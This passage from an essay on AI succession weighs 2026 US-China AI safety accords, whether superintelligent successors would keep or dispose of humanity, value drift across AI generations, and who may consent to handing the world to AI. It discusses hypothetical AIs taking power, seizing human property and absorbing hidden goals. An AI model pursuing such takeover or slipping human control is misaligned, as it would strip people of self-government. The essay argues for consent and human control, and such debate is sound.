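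Governments have agreed on even less that anyone can check. In September the White House and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The same month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel between their governments for AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

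When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in an interview afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which reports the interview. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement also covers only military decisions, so AI could still run a country's economy, courts and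 laboratories without human involvement.

So Sutton's description of a divided world is still accurate. By December 2026, no group of rivals had accepted a limit on AI that required real sacrifice and that the others could verify. But this division doesn't make succession inevitable. The people best placed to bring it about say they don't want to lose control, and each cites the others as the reason for hurrying. If they are telling the truth, they face a coordination problem, which people can sometimes solve.

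### Would powerful successors keep us?

If they don't solve it and AI comes to hold power, or if people decide to share the world with minds much greater than their own, coexistence might be only a stage on the way to replacement. Torres thinks it would be, and predicts that posthumans would find us useless. We would keep using resources that they could put to what they considered better purposes, and they might even think it kinder to get rid of us. Torres quotes Yudkowsky wondering whether people are "kind of too sad in some ways".

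The worry about sadness is the easiest to answer. A decent being that found us sad would try to cheer us up, as we do with sad friends, and would ask before doing anything drastic. The worry about resources is more serious. Defenders of coexistence can begin by saying that we need very few of them. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Successors who captured all the rest could leave us our whole planet, with its weather and harvests, by giving up less than a billionth of the energy available to them. That fraction wouldn't grow as they gained more resources.

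This helps only if AIs can get what they want somewhere other than Earth. In the early decades, nearly all the factories, mines and power stations would be on Earth, with people living among them. Even later, a mind that didn't care about us at all would have no reason to give up even a billionth of its resources for us, just as a person who doesn't care about ants won't walk round an anthill to spare them. When Christiano hoped that AIs would leave us a trillionth of the universe, he was assuming they would care about us a little.

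Law might protect us even if AIs had no affection for us. Many AIs with different owners and aims would need property rules in order to trade without fighting, and they might hesitate to rob humans in case their own property was next. Sutton's proposal to treat AIs as citizens could help, because humans and AIs would have lived under the same laws before the AIs became much stronger. But strong groups have often followed the law among themselves and broken it when dealing with outsiders. European settlers in North America had elaborate rules about land, yet they took much of it from peoples they had signed treaties with. If AIs could easily tell human property from their own, they could take ours without much danger to theirs.

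Torres's argument is weakest where it assumes that posthumans would keep only what was useful to them. People, by contrast, look after parents who can no longer work and spend money on protecting pandas. Patel suggested to Sutton that we should treat AIs somewhat as we treat our children, whose careers we can't plan but whom we can bring up to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are universal values we can all agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop us from giving our children a good education.

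He is right that builders don't need a complete moral theory to make an AI that would object to killing people, but the objection also has to last. If each generation of AIs had a 99.9% chance of passing it on to the next, the chance that it survived 1,000 generations would be about 37%. If AIs redesigned themselves every month, 1,000 generations would take 83 years. Sutton described one way the objection might be lost. An AI could send out copies of itself to learn new things, and the knowledge they brought back might contain viruses or hidden goals that changed the AI that absorbed it.

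The calculation may be too pessimistic because it treats every generation as a separate gamble. An AI that cared about us would want its successors to care too, and it would be better than we are at checking them. Lasting coexistence under much stronger minds is therefore possible, but it would depend on the first ones' values and on how well they guarded those values. If people kept real power of their own, as OpenAI proposes, they would have something to fall back on when those values failed.

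### Resignation isn't consent

The AI builder who saw no future for humanity except under a superintelligence told Teslo that this was not his preferred outcome, but he thought it was already too late to stop. His greatest fear was that everyone might die, and he thought being ruled by a benevolent machine would be much better than that. He sounded to Teslo as if someone else had made the decision. She had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and had already found that such thinking was not unusual there. Her conversations aren't a survey, and she warns that people close to a technology aren't especially good at predicting its effects on society.

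The remark is odd, coming from someone who is building the thing he says nobody can stop. He may be right that he couldn't stop it by resigning, but if thousands of engineers carry on because each thinks the others will, their belief is partly self-fulfilling. He also hadn't agreed to what he described, just as a prisoner who stops struggling because the door is locked hasn't consented to stay. Telling people that succession is inevitable means telling them they can't refuse it, but they can consent only if they know what is being proposed, are able to refuse, and would make a difference by refusing.

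Sutton said he wants change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. That is inconsistent with arguing that succession will come regardless of what people want, unless he expects everyone to eventually agree to it.

### Could a majority agree for everyone?

No vote could justify the killing in a *forced replacement*. You may risk your own life for a cause, but eight billion people have no right to decide that one person who wants to go on living should die. Shiller, who rules out force, would presumably agree.

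*Peaceful replacement* is different because each couple can decide whether to take part by having no children. If 99.9% of humanity stopped having children, the remaining 0.1% would still be 8.3 million people, and the species would continue if they had enough children to replace themselves. So when replacement is voluntary, a small minority can prevent extinction. Anyone who wanted to end the species would have to persuade every community or use force against those that refused, and then the replacement would no longer be peaceful. However, the refusers would need land, hospitals and some independence, and the majority could make their refusal ineffective by giving all of that to machines.

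People can't decide individually whether to hand the government of the world to an AI, because the decision would apply to everyone. Teslo discusses an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who would be willing to let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. She asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play. Even a majority's consent might not be enough. We let majorities decide about taxes and roads partly because the losers keep their basic rights and may win a later vote, but no later vote could reverse a permanent handover.

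Requiring everyone's agreement would be too strict, since one person could then block anything. Waiting also affects people who haven't agreed to it, such as the 85-year-old who hopes that superintelligence will save her. A reasonable compromise would let ordinary majorities decide on reversible steps, such as letting an AI run a city's hospitals for five years, and require far wider agreement for irreversible ones. In the Blue Rose poll, most Americans rejected a world run by superintelligent AI, so the idea lacks even majority support in the United States.

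We can't ask future people, and what they would say depends on which of them we create. The people of 2300 will probably be glad if we keep humanity going, and happy AIs would probably be glad to have replaced us. Each group would approve of the decision that created it, so we can't use either group's approval to choose between the decisions. The AIs' approval would be even weaker evidence if their designers had built them to approve. We can, however, leave the decision open to whoever comes next, which is part of the value of waiting.

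If some AIs turn out to be conscious, they should have a say in how they live too. It would be hard to justify permanent human control to minds that were our equals in every way that mattered, and Sutton has a point that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be wrong. But they can have a fair say in a world they share with us without having a right to one of their own.

### Who may decide to build them?

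Sutton told Patel that most people have never had much influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states. That is true, but it is a problem, and it doesn't entitle another small group to make decisions of that size for everyone else.

AI developers know more than the rest of us about what their systems can do, so we should listen to them, but like the surgeon, they still need permission. They also stand to gain from going ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees with Amodei about the danger of a race to the bottom, which is why he wants to stop trusting people like Amodei with so much power. Lifland expects governments to make serious mistakes if they can block dangerous models, but he thinks this is still better than relying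 on companies to judge their own work in the public interest.

A company can still slow down, or decide not to build something, without anyone's permission, although this may disappoint people who would have benefited. But it needs permission to take a serious risk with everyone's lives, or to end human government, even if it expects the result to be wonderful.

The same difference applies to states. The United States and China could properly agree with each other to slow down, since everyone else would lose some time but keep whatever choices they had. But they couldn't properly agree to hand the Earth over to AI, because about four-fifths of the world's people are citizens of neither country.
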